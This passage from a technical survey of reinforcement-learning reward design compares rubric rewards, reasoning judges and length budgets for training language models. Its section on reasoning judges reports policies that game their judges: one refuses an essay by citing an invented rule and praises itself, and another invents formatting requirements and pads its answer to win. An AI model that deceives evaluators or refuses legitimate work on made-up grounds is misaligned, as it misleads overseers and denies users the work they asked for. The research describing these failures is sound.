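The outcome reward covers the correctness and format of the answer, $L$ is the length of the reasoning, $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference length, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the weights on the rubric score and the length penalty. If the outcome stays the same, extra reasoning raises the total reward only when it raises the rubric score by more than $\delta/(\gamma L_{\text{ref}})$ per extra token. With $\gamma = \delta$ and a reference length of 1,000 tokens, meeting a criterion with a weight of 0.1 raises the total only if it takes fewer than 100 extra tokens.

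With all three terms in place, the length of the reasoning stabilised without collapsing. The length term may not be the only cause, because the evolving rubric, unlike the initial one, can include criteria that penalise recurring faults.

### Judges that reason before they score

Better verification reduced the growth in answer length in Scale AI's runs, and a judge that reasons before it scores might reduce it further. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with judges that score immediately. The study used one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. Smaller judges were trained on its grades and supplied the reward for GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b then evaluated the resulting policies.

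Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge, while the large model rated them lower and lower. A bigger judge only delayed this, and neither adding a KL penalty nor giving the judge a rubric for each prompt prevented it. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from both their own judge and the large model.

The best of these policies did this by deceiving the judges. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits, refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and then praised its own refusal. The large model scored this answer 9 out of 9.

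Liu and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so their experiment does not show whether reasoning judges cause more or less length inflation. The only numerical evidence is indirect and comes from testing two Llama policies on Arena-Hard, with and without the correction for length and formatting. One policy was trained with a reasoning judge that scored single answers, and the other with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers.

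| Judge used in training | Prompts | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores single answers | Creative writing | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Scores single answers | Hard prompts | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Compares pairs | Creative writing | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Compares pairs | Hard prompts | 97.2% | 86.2% |

The correction lowers the scores of the policy trained on comparisons and raises those of the other policy. This suggests that only the first policy gained from length or formatting, but it does not separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

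An example from the policy trained on comparisons shows how length can help a policy deceive a judge. The task was to write a short program that takes screenshots from a video. The policy wrote the program, invented a set of strict formatting requirements, repeated the program in that format, and added long runs of end-of-document markers and praise for its own work. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, treated the invented requirements as the user's. It described this answer as concise and the competing answer, an ordinary program with usage instructions, as verbose.

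GPT-4.1 had instructions from the benchmark to consider whether answers were verbose or excessive, and the prompt for the training judges included a rule that an answer should contain no more than the user had asked for. Telling a judge to penalise excess is therefore an unreliable way to limit length, at least once a policy has learned to manipulate the judge.

### Rubrics that made answers shorter

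Rubric training can also shorten answers substantially. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 reusable criteria, condensed from the rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as turning a description of symptoms into a clinical note. For each conversation, a language model selects the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average, and each counts equally.

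They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO using this reward. For comparison, they also trained with the physicians' original rubrics and with a fixed list of five general criteria. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Reward | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 | 536 |
| Five fixed criteria | 601 | 503 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 425 | 447 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 | 422 |

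Health-SCORE shortened answers by 47%, and the physicians' rubrics shortened them by 38%. The reasoning also got shorter, although the judge saw only the final answer. By contrast, reasoning grew rapidly in NVIDIA's Nemotron training, which also judged only the final answer.

The Health-SCORE policies' answers remained useful, whereas some rewards shrink answers to almost nothing. On similar tasks, these policies scored about as well on the physicians' rubrics as policies trained directly on those rubrics. They also beat policies trained on the fixed criteria or on rubrics that a language model had written for each prompt.

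In one example, a user described a child's ear infection and asked for the details to be written as a standard clinical note. The original model added physical examination findings that the user had not mentioned, a list of warning symptoms and advice on painkillers. The trained model's note contained only the facts the user had supplied. The score rose from −0.25 to 0.82.

Two of the 29 criteria directly favour this kind of brevity. One forbids invented clinical information, and the other discourages long, redundant or verbose answers. When the second criterion is selected, it accounts for about 9% of the reward on average, roughly as much as all the absence-based criteria together in Scale AI's medical rubrics.

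However, the general criterion against long answers cannot explain most of the reduction. Training on the physicians' rubrics alone shortened answers by 258 tokens, about four-fifths of the 319-token reduction with Health-SCORE. The physicians' rubrics probably include similar criteria for some conversations, since the 29 criteria came from them.

During training, Yang and colleagues put the selected criteria in the policy's prompt as well as in the reward. Some of the shortening may therefore come from the model following a written instruction to be brief, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the reward.

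### Penalties work only if the judge notices the fault

Adding penalties for padding is a simple way to balance a rubric. Rubric designers calculate these penalties in different ways, but the choice often makes no difference to GRPO. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the total available points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The general formula in Scale AI's paper instead awards points for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all the weights.

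Suppose a rubric has 10 points for content and a 5-point penalty for padding, and two answers each earn 6 points for content, but one is padded. Under the first method, the padded answer scores 0.1 and the other 0.6. Under the second, they score 0.40 and 0.73. GRPO's normalisation removes these differences in level and scale, so both methods give the same advantages. The advantages differ only when an answer's penalties exceed its points. The first method then gives the answer zero, and further faults don't lower its score.

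Whether the judge detects padding matters more. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and one criterion was whether the response was too brief, too verbose or about right. The judge correctly identified 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose. The test is small, so the exact rates are uncertain. At a detection rate of 14%, a 5-point penalty for verbosity would lower a verbose answer's score by only 0.7 points on average, and adding a single one-point fact would more than offset that.

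### What decides the direction

These experiments fit a simple condition. Adding a passage to an answer raises the expected reward if

$$\sum_{k \in \text{presence}} w_k\, \Delta p_k \;>\; \sum_{k \in \text{absence}} w_k\, \Delta f_k$$

where $\Delta p_k$ is how much the passage raises the chance that the judge credits presence-based criterion $k$, and $\Delta f_k$ is how much it raises the chance that the judge finds fault $k$. The weights are only one part of this. A lenient judge increases the left side by crediting loose matches, and an inattentive one reduces the right side by missing faults.

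The balance of weights between presence-based and absence-based criteria does not by itself determine whether training lengthens or shortens answers. By Scale AI's classification, HealthBench's criteria are mostly presence-based, yet training on HealthBench rubrics shortened answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The health data tasks may have more absence-based criteria than the benchmark as a whole, but the type of task probably matters too. When someone asks for a clinical note based on supplied facts, anything beyond those facts is likely to be repetition or invention. With an open medical question, there is nearly always another relevant fact to add.

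How much a model can gain by adding or removing content depends on what its answers contain before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially earned only 27.6% of the presence-based weight in Scale AI's medical rubrics, so it could gain a lot by including more. The original model in the Health-SCORE example had already included findings that the rubric penalised, so it could raise its score by deleting them.

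Whether the policy's prompt includes the criteria may matter as much. When the Scale AI researchers added each question's rubric to the untrained model's prompt, the reference panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.75. In the weak-verifier run, where the policy answered without the rubric, the panel's score never exceeded 0.38. The untrained model could therefore already write most of what the rubrics required, but without them its prompt did not specify which points would be rewarded. A policy without the rubric can improve its chances by covering more possibilities, much as the emotion model did when it listed extra words. This is less necessary when the prompt includes the criteria, which may be one reason why Yang and colleagues' answers did not grow.

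Comparisons between the studies are uncertain because they differ in model, task and prompt, but comparisons within each study are more reliable. In Scale AI's runs, changing the verifier affected how much answers grew, but they grew with both verifiers. In Yang and colleagues' runs, answers shrank by different amounts under the three rewards, one of which used five fixed criteria that included completeness. The direction of the change in each study therefore came from something its runs had in common, most likely the starting model, the task or the wording of the prompts.

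## How length budgets are written into the reward

Developers who cannot remove a length bias from the scorer can offset it with a length term in the reward. Developers also add the same kinds of terms to right-or-wrong rewards, usually to save computation. Most are short formulas, and many of their failures follow directly from the formula.

The earlier example of four answers, with 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, helps to compare the budgets. Quality falls from 0.60 to 0.45 as length rises, but the biased score rises from 0.80 to 0.95, or by 0.0005 per token. A budget therefore restores the right order only if it subtracts more than 0.0005 per token over the whole range. For budgets that need a right-or-wrong verdict instead of a score, the lengths stay the same, the 200-token answer is wrong and the other three are right.

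### The hard cap

The simplest budget cuts every output at $L_{\max}$ tokens before scoring it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used this to shorten the output of existing reasoning models:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L_{\max} \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cap covers reasoning and answer together, and a line in the prompt states the limit. There is no penalty weight to tune.

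The design works only if the policy can sometimes finish within the cap. If every answer in a group exceeds it, they all get zero reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Hou and colleagues therefore lower the cap in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each round, they look for checkpoints whose accuracy on older contest problems is at most 10% (relative) below the original model's, and continue from the one with the shortest answers.

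This selection rule can also fail. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, tried the same caps on newer models that write much longer outputs. Nearly every output hit the limit, accuracy on the validation problems fell to almost zero, and no checkpoint qualified, so they had to allow 32,000 tokens in validation while keeping the cap in training. The initial cap can also be looser. The hard-cap baselines in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) used caps of 16,000 tokens, the most that any of the paper's experiments allowed, and 8,000 tokens, the average length of the model's answers to the training problems.

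In the four-answer example, a cap of 500 tokens changes nothing, and the longest answer still scores highest. A cap of 350 tokens, with a score of zero for anything longer, gives scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0 and 0. The 300-token answer now scores highest, although the 200-token one is better. The reward still favours longer answers below the cap, so answers tend to grow until they reach it. In 2020, summaries from OpenAI's summarisation models grew to the maximum length allowed.

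### A penalty that starts near the cap

*DAPO* objects that a hard cap adds noise to the reward, because it punishes sound reasoning only for being long. One remedy is to leave truncated answers out of the loss, but then nothing discourages them. The other is a penalty that grows gradually over a zone of $L_{\text{zone}}$ tokens below the cap:

$$P(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{zone}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{zone}}) - L}{L_{\text{zone}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{zone}} < L \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

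In the original experiments, the penalty began at 16,384 tokens and reached −1 at the cap of 20,480. It was added to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer that finishes at the cap therefore earns 0, more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. If the rewards were 1 and 0 instead, both answers would earn 0.

The penalty also applies to wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO would scale differences in the penalty up to full-sized advantages, as in Yu's test of a length penalty. DAPO avoids this by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so a developer who copies the penalty without this filter is not protected.

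Suppose the four-answer example has a cap of 500 tokens and a penalty zone of 200. The penalties are then 0, 0, −0.5 and −1, and which answer wins depends on the weight $w$ that multiplies them.

| Weight | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens | 500 tokens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Three-way tie |
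| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 300 |

As the weight passes 0.1, the answer with the highest reward switches from the longest one to the 300-token one. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.0005 per token inside the zone, which exactly cancels the rise in the score there. Outside the zone, the scorer still favours longer answers, so no weight can make the 200-token answer win. To correct the scorer over the whole range, the penalty would have to start at or below the length of the best answer.

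The penalty's weight also has to suit the scale of the main reward. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) used DAPO's penalty when training a model that writes floor plans for apartment buildings. Their reward combined graded checks of the geometry with scores from a reward model trained on architects' preferences. Those scores had no fixed range, so the researchers passed them through a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1, to stop them from dominating the other terms. This also keeps a length penalty of at most 1 from becoming negligible.

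### A target stated in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the prompt set the budget. During training they append an instruction to think for $n$ tokens, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The exact form of their reward penalises any distance from this target:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - L|$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. The formula assumes that the prompt writer knows how long the output should be. If a problem needs 500 tokens and the target is 3,000, a correct 500-token answer loses 0.75, so the policy learns to pad. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward favours matching the target even when fewer tokens would do. A correct answer that misses the target by enough can also score below a wrong one. When the target is 100 tokens, a correct answer of 3,800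 tokens scores −0.11, while a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens scores 0.

The maximum form uses multiplication instead:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - L) + \delta,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the factor between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is 0.5. Wrong answers get a reward of 0. A correct answer gets 0.5 at the target length. The reward rises steadily for shorter correct answers, reaching 1 at 1,667 tokens under the target, and falls at the same rate for longer ones, reaching 0 at 1,667 tokens over. The stated maximum is therefore soft, since a correct answer 1,000 tokens over the limit still gets 0.2. Aggarwal and Welleck added $\delta$ so that a correct answer slightly over budget would still get a higher reward than a wrong one.

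With a target of 300, the exact form turns the four scores into 0.77, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89. The longest answer still scores highest because the scorer's bias outweighs the penalty, but the 300-token answer overtakes it once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.0005. If the developer replaces the verdict in the maximum form with the score, the results are 0.424, 0.425, 0.423 and 0.418, so the 300-token answer leads by 0.001. GRPO then scales these small differences up to advantages of 0.56, 0.93, 0.19 and −1.67.

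The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver used both forms to train a reasoning model. The developers trained with the exact form for about 300 steps to teach the model to follow a budget, then with the maximum form for about 100 steps to shorten its reasoning where possible. They replaced the random targets with five fixed ones between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens to speed up learning.

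### Penalties relative to the group

A budget can also compare each answer with the others to the same prompt, so that nobody has to choose a number of tokens. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used the shortest and longest answers in the group as reference points. Li and colleagues give the term for a correct answer as

$$S_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

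The shortest answer gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5, before weighting. Wrong answers can incur the penalty but not the bonus.

With a weight of 0.2, and with every answer treated as correct, the term changes the four scores to 0.900, 0.883, 0.867 and 0.850. This is the first design to give the best answer the highest score, because it acts over the whole range of lengths. Any weight above 0.15 gives the same order. But the penalty per token depends on the spread of lengths in the group. If a fifth answer has 3,200 tokens, the penalty per token falls to a tenth, and the original four return to their biased order. If a group contains only a 400-token answer and a 402-token one, the two-token difference changes the reward as much as a 300-token difference did before. When all the answers are wrong, only the longer half lose reward, so the policy learns to give short wrong answers. Li and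 colleagues report that training with this term collapsed, and they attribute the collapse to the additive penalty on wrong answers.

Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) proposed a penalty for correct answers only. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write it as

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{L_i - \bar L_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma_{\text{correct}}}\right)\right)$$

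The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the correct answers of 300, 400 and 500 tokens earn 0.955, 0.900 and 0.845, and the wrong 200-token answer earns 0. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

The weakness is the division by the standard deviation. Correct answers of 398, 400 and 402 tokens would earn the same three rewards. Li and colleagues point out that a policy tends to answer easy prompts at a consistent length, so a deviation of a few tokens counts as a large one. On hard prompts lengths vary widely, and hundreds of extra tokens lower the reward only slightly. The policy therefore shortens easy answers too much and hard ones too little. In one of their examples, a model trained this way was asked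 to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, and it wrote a single line of reasoning and gave a wrong answer.

Another problem is that $\alpha$ cancels out when all the answers are correct, because the penalty is then the only difference between them. If all four answers in the example are correct, their advantages are about 1.32, 0.50, −0.50 and −1.32 for any positive $\alpha$. The update therefore suppresses two correct answers, even if the developer meant the penalty to be weak. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own length term.

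DRPO, which Nohara and colleagues included in their comparison, avoids this by leaving the reward unchanged. It gives each correct answer a weight that falls with length and normalises the weights among correct answers only. Long correct answers receive less reinforcement than short ones, but training never penalises them.

### A budget from the median

Zheng and colleagues set the budget $m$ to the median length of the correct answers in the group. The reward is

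$$r_i = \begin{cases} \min\!\left(1,\; \cos\dfrac{\pi L_i}{2m} + \lambda\right) & \text{if correct and } L_i < m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At their setting of $\lambda = 0.8$, the cosine does little to provide the gentle landing they describe. Every correct answer shorter than about 87% of the median length earns the full reward of 1. The reward then falls to 0.8 as length approaches the median, and drops to 0 at the median.

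In the example, the median length of the three correct answers is 400 tokens. The 300-token answer gets a reward of 1, while the correct answers of 400 and 500 tokens get 0, the same as the wrong answer, so the update suppresses all three equally. If the policy solves a hard prompt only once, that answer's length is the median, so it also gets 0. With a higher percentile, more of the correct answers would be rewarded, but a lone correct answer would still get 0 unless the developer changed "shorter than" to "no longer than".

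The budget depends on the median length of the policy's correct answers, so it shrinks as those answers get shorter. The formula sets no minimum budget, so the reward keeps favouring shorter answers. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a self-tightening curriculum. In their main run, accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps, so they rely on stopping training early.

### A price that depends on difficulty

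Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, charge for every token, at a price that depends on how often the policy solves the prompt. If $p$ is the share of correct answers among the $K$ attempts, the reward is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\, L_i \max\!\left(p,\; \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

According to the abstract, the penalty scales inversely with the solve rate, but in the formula the penalty per token is largest on prompts that the policy always solves and smallest on those it rarely solves. The design uses the solve rate to estimate how much reasoning a problem needs. But a problem that the policy solves reliably can still need long reasoning, and it then gets the largest penalty per token.

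Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.0002. If three of four answers are correct, the penalty is 0.00015 per token and the rewards are −0.03, 0.955, 0.94 and 0.925. If all four are wrong, the floor of $1/K$ sets the penalty at 0.00005 per token, and the rewards are −0.010, −0.015, −0.020 and −0.025. These penalties are small, as intended for a hard prompt, but ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the effect of their size. The shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34. If all four are correct, the penalty per token is four times as high, but the advantages are the same. The adjustment for difficulty therefore disappears on the easiest and hardest prompts, unless the optimiser omits that division.

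This cancellation may explain why Xiang and colleagues needed a coefficient of only $10^{-7}$. At that value, a 10,000-token answer loses just 0.001 of reward, even on a prompt that the policy always solves.

### Length as a constraint with a learned price

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the developer choose an average length $B$ and have training find the price that achieves it. Formally, the policy should maximise the expected task reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[L] \le B$. Each answer is scored as

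$$r' = r - \lambda \max\!\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\; 0\right)$$

After each batch, with average length $\bar L$, the price $\lambda$ is updated:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\!\left(\Lambda,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\frac{\bar L - B}{B}\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Lambda$ is the maximum weight on the length penalty. The weight rises while answers are too long on average and falls when they are short enough. If it reaches zero, training is ordinary GRPO again.

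The four answers average 350 tokens, and the budget is 300. With a step size of 0.01, the penalty weight would rise by about 0.0017 per step, so if the lengths stayed the same, it would take about 90 steps to reach 0.15. At that weight the answers of 300, 400 and 500 tokens tie at 0.85, and at higher weights the 300-token answer wins. The best answer, which has 200 tokens, never wins. Removing the maximum with zero from the formula would fix this example, because saving tokens would then raise the reward below the budget too. Liu and colleagues tried that version, and early in training the policy collapsed to extremely short, degenerate outputs.

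For right-or-wrong rewards, Liu and colleagues suggest the ceiling $\Lambda = B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $B$ is the length budget and $L_{\max}$ is the training cap. Below this ceiling, any correct answer within the cap scores higher than a wrong one. They also prove, under idealised conditions, that the expected reward ends within $B/L_{\max}$ of the best that the constraint allows. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, the expected reward could still fall short by 0.5, equivalent to losing the correct answer on half of all problems. They call the bound conservative.

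The effect of the length penalty also stops scaling with the penalty's size when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. Even a very small penalty then produces full-sized advantages, provided that some answers exceed the budget.

### Choices that every design has to make

The designs combine a small number of choices.

| Design | Source of the limit | Answers under the limit | Wrong answers |
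|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | One cap for all prompts | No effect | No effect |
| DAPO | One threshold for all prompts | No effect | Same penalty |
| L1, exact | Number in the prompt | Penalty for being short | Same penalty |
| L1, maximum | Number in the prompt | More reward for shorter | No effect |
| Kimi k1.5 | Shortest and longest in the group | More reward for shorter | Penalty but no bonus |
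| Arora and Zanette | Average of correct answers | More reward for shorter | No effect |
| HMPO | Median of correct answers | Almost no effect | No effect |
| ALP (Xiang and colleagues) | None; a price per token | More reward for shorter | Same price |
| LACONIC | Average over all prompts | No effect | Same penalty |

A length budget can be global or set for each prompt. A global limit matches how developers plan computing budgets, but it is too loose for easy prompts and may be too tight for hard ones. Liu and colleagues limited the average length so that hard problems could use tokens saved on easy ones. Their formula allows this only in part, because it penalises every answer over the budget whenever the penalty's weight is above zero. Per-prompt limits adapt to difficulty, but those based on the policy's own answers can keep falling during training.

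A one-sided length budget changes the reward only for answers over the limit. It cannot reward extreme brevity, but it leaves any bias towards longer answers intact below the limit. A two-sided budget also changes the reward for shorter answers, either penalising them, as the exact form of L1 does, or rewarding them, as Kimi k1.5 did. Rewarding shorter answers can correct a scorer's length bias over the whole range, but it risks making answers collapse to extreme brevity.

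Gating, which applies the length term only to correct answers, removes the reward for short wrong answers but also any pressure against long wrong ones, which loss averaging already tends to lengthen. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) instead penalizes wrong answers less the longer they are. A correct answer earns 2 at zero length and 1 at the length limit, while a wrong answer earns −10 at zero length and 0 at the limit. This encourages the policy to keep trying on hard problems, but it also lets a wrong answer avoid nearly all of its penalty by padding.

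A length budget can apply from the start of training or be introduced later. Applying it from the start can remove reasoning that the policy has not yet learned to use. In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore first reward drops in the policy's uncertainty as it reasons, and add the length term only in a second phase. They measured the alignment between the two rewards' gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, as −0.45 before training, a clear conflict, and −0.05 after the first phase. This conflict is specific to their uncertainty reward, so it is weaker evidence for delaying a budget in general.

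Most of these formulas use the length of the whole output, which in a reasoning model is mostly reasoning. If a model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer, doubling the answer adds only about 5% to the total, so the budget hardly affects the answer's length. Counting only the answer puts no limit on the reasoning. If the budget counts only the reasoning, the policy can get around it by working through the problem in the answer instead.

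The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, describes a penalty that targets such misplaced reasoning without counting tokens. The developers reduced the reward for correct answers according to how many words such as "wait" and "hmm" they contained, in three steps of increasing severity. They exempted tasks that called for long reasoning. Near the end of training, mathematics answers averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which suggests that the answers also became shorter. A policy can easily evade this penalty by dropping the words and keeping the same reasoning.

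### Why graded scores have no natural gate

With right-or-wrong rewards, gating a length penalty on correctness is the same as multiplying the reward by a length factor. Li and colleagues show this by writing the factor as one minus the penalty. Under either method, a correct answer earns one minus the penalty and a wrong answer earns zero.

Graded scores have no point at which an answer becomes correct. A reward model trained on preference pairs learns only differences between scores, so a score of 0.85 does not mean success. A developer can choose a threshold above which the length penalty applies, but then a better answer can earn less. If the threshold is 0.82 and answers above it lose 0.0005 per token, a 300-token answer that scores 0.81 keeps its full score, while one of the same length that scores 0.83 drops to 0.68. The policy would earn more by staying just below the threshold. Li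 and colleagues tried several thresholds with a reward model, and all of them did worse than ordinary GRPO.

The threshold also determines which answer wins. In the four-answer example with the same penalty rate, a threshold of 0.82 exempts only the 200-token answer, which wins with 0.80 while the others tie at 0.70. A threshold of 0.92 penalises only the 500-token answer, and the 400-token one wins with 0.90. The gate uses the biased score, so extra length can itself push an answer over the threshold. Setting the threshold relative to the group avoids choosing a fixed number, but some answers would then count as successes even when all of them were bad.

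Multiplying the whole score by a length factor, as Li and colleagues' method GR³ does, avoids the jump at the threshold, but it requires scores that are never negative. If a bad answer scores −2 and its length lowers the factor to 0.5, the result is −1, so padding raises its reward. Li and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a reference answer's score from the answer's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

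Near-ties are still a problem when the reward is multiplied by a length factor. If four mediocre answers all score about 0.4, the length factor accounts for most of the difference in their rewards, and GRPO scales that difference up into full-sized advantages. With right-or-wrong rewards, a developer can find groups whose answers all tie and discard them, as DAPO does. Graded scores rarely tie exactly, so the developer would have to choose how close the scores must be before a group is discarded.

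## Budget trials on tasks with a checkable answer

Mathematics and programming tasks give the clearest measure of how much a length budget harms performance. Answers are graded on correctness regardless of length, so accuracy falls if the budget removes reasoning that the policy needed. On an open-ended task, a lower score after shortening could mean that the answer lost something useful or only that the judge scores long answers higher.

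On tasks with a checkable answer, length grows mainly because more reasoning can raise the chance of a right answer, so there is no biased score for a budget to correct. The budget cuts reasoning, some of it useful, and the trials measure how much can be cut before accuracy drops.

### Accuracy at a set number of tokens

L1 shows the trade-off most directly because its prompt states the target length, so one policy can answer the same problem at several lengths. Aggarwal and Welleck started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained it for 700 steps with the exact form of their reward and 120 more with the maximum form, then tested targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens.

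Each doubling of the token count raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Aggarwal and Welleck also forced the original model to stop at the same lengths, and L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher at 512 and 1,024 tokens. L1 had learned to write complete short solutions, whereas the original model was often cut off partway through a long one.

Their control was the same model trained further with a 4,000-token limit but no length target. The exact form scored about 1% below it, mostly because of AIME 2025, where the control could write very long solutions to the hardest problems. The maximum form matched the control and sometimes used half as many tokens as the exact form, which writes up to the full target even on easy problems. But the control's limit was tight compared with the 24,000 tokens used to train the original model. Aggarwal and Welleck only predict that L1 would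 catch up with the original model after training at greater lengths.

L1 followed its length targets well on average, with an error of about 3% on mathematics. Overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that average, but the typical error on a single answer (the root mean square) was 18%. On general-knowledge questions the average error was 41%, mostly because the policy did not use all of a large budget on questions that need little reasoning.

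### A hard cap with a better optimiser

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) report large cuts in answer length with no apparent loss of accuracy, whereas L1's curve suggests that every cut lowers accuracy somewhat. They trained two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on the same 40,000 problems and gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy (%) and average length before and after training.

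| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3 → 87.0 | 5,500 → 1,652 | 93.6 → 94.2 | 3,999 → 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.8 → 34.4 | 16,916 → 3,551 | 55.4 → 55.6 | 13,241 → 3,230 |
| AMC | 62.0 → 70.5 | 10,967 → 2,537 | 82.9 → 84.4 | 7,461 → 2,512 |
| Minerva | 38.4 → 43.6 | 7,494 → 2,029 | 49.8 → 53.9 | 5,199 → 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 44.1 → 48.3 | 11,620 → 2,563 | 58.2 → 60.5 | 8,837 → 2,592 |

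Average length fell by 77% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one, and accuracy rose on every benchmark. Both changes are measured against the models before this training, so the reductions in length are not compression rates in the usual sense, and the gains in accuracy include whatever the extra training would have added without a cap.

Hard caps reduced accuracy in earlier trials. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, because a tight cap makes the advantages noisier. GRPO's accuracy on AIME kept falling. Normalising the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's, raised accuracy by about three points at the same length.

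Clipping also made the policy's answers less varied. It affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that the model uses to start a new line of reasoning, and clipping stopped training from making them more likely. Liu and colleagues therefore raised the upper clipping limit.

The third problem was that many prompts gave no training signal. At the start, all 16 attempts earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, usually because every attempt was too long. Later, all 16 were right on about 40% of the prompts. Neither kind of group contributes to the update, so the prompts that the policy could already finish within the 4,000-token cap dominated training, and responses settled at around 2,000 tokens. Once the researchers discarded both kinds of group and drew replacements, length fell quickly and then rose again as the policy learned to use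 the full cap.

With all three changes in place, the choice of penalty mattered much less. Liu and colleagues tried the maximum form of L1, a cosine-shaped penalty and a difficulty-based one called Laser. None produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the others did. Each gave a different balance on the same trade-off between length and accuracy. The plain cap took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the cap.

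On AIME, the 7B model's wrong answers shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131 on average, and its right answers from 245 to 108. After accounting for the model's accuracy, nearly four-fifths of the reduction came from wrong answers. This may explain why, when Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce GFPO, a method that samples 16 answers and trains only on the shortest 8, answers became longer than without it. They suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers that training would otherwise have suppressed.

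When Liu and colleagues applied a 6,000-token version of the cap to a stronger model, Nemotron-Nano-8B, average length fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735. But AIME accuracy also fell, from 66.4% to 63.5%, while three other benchmarks improved slightly. They attribute the loss to public training problems that are too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy without more training by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down by 30%. AIME accuracy rose to 66.7%, and average length rose to 3,237 tokens.

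### Penalties that wait until the policy is right

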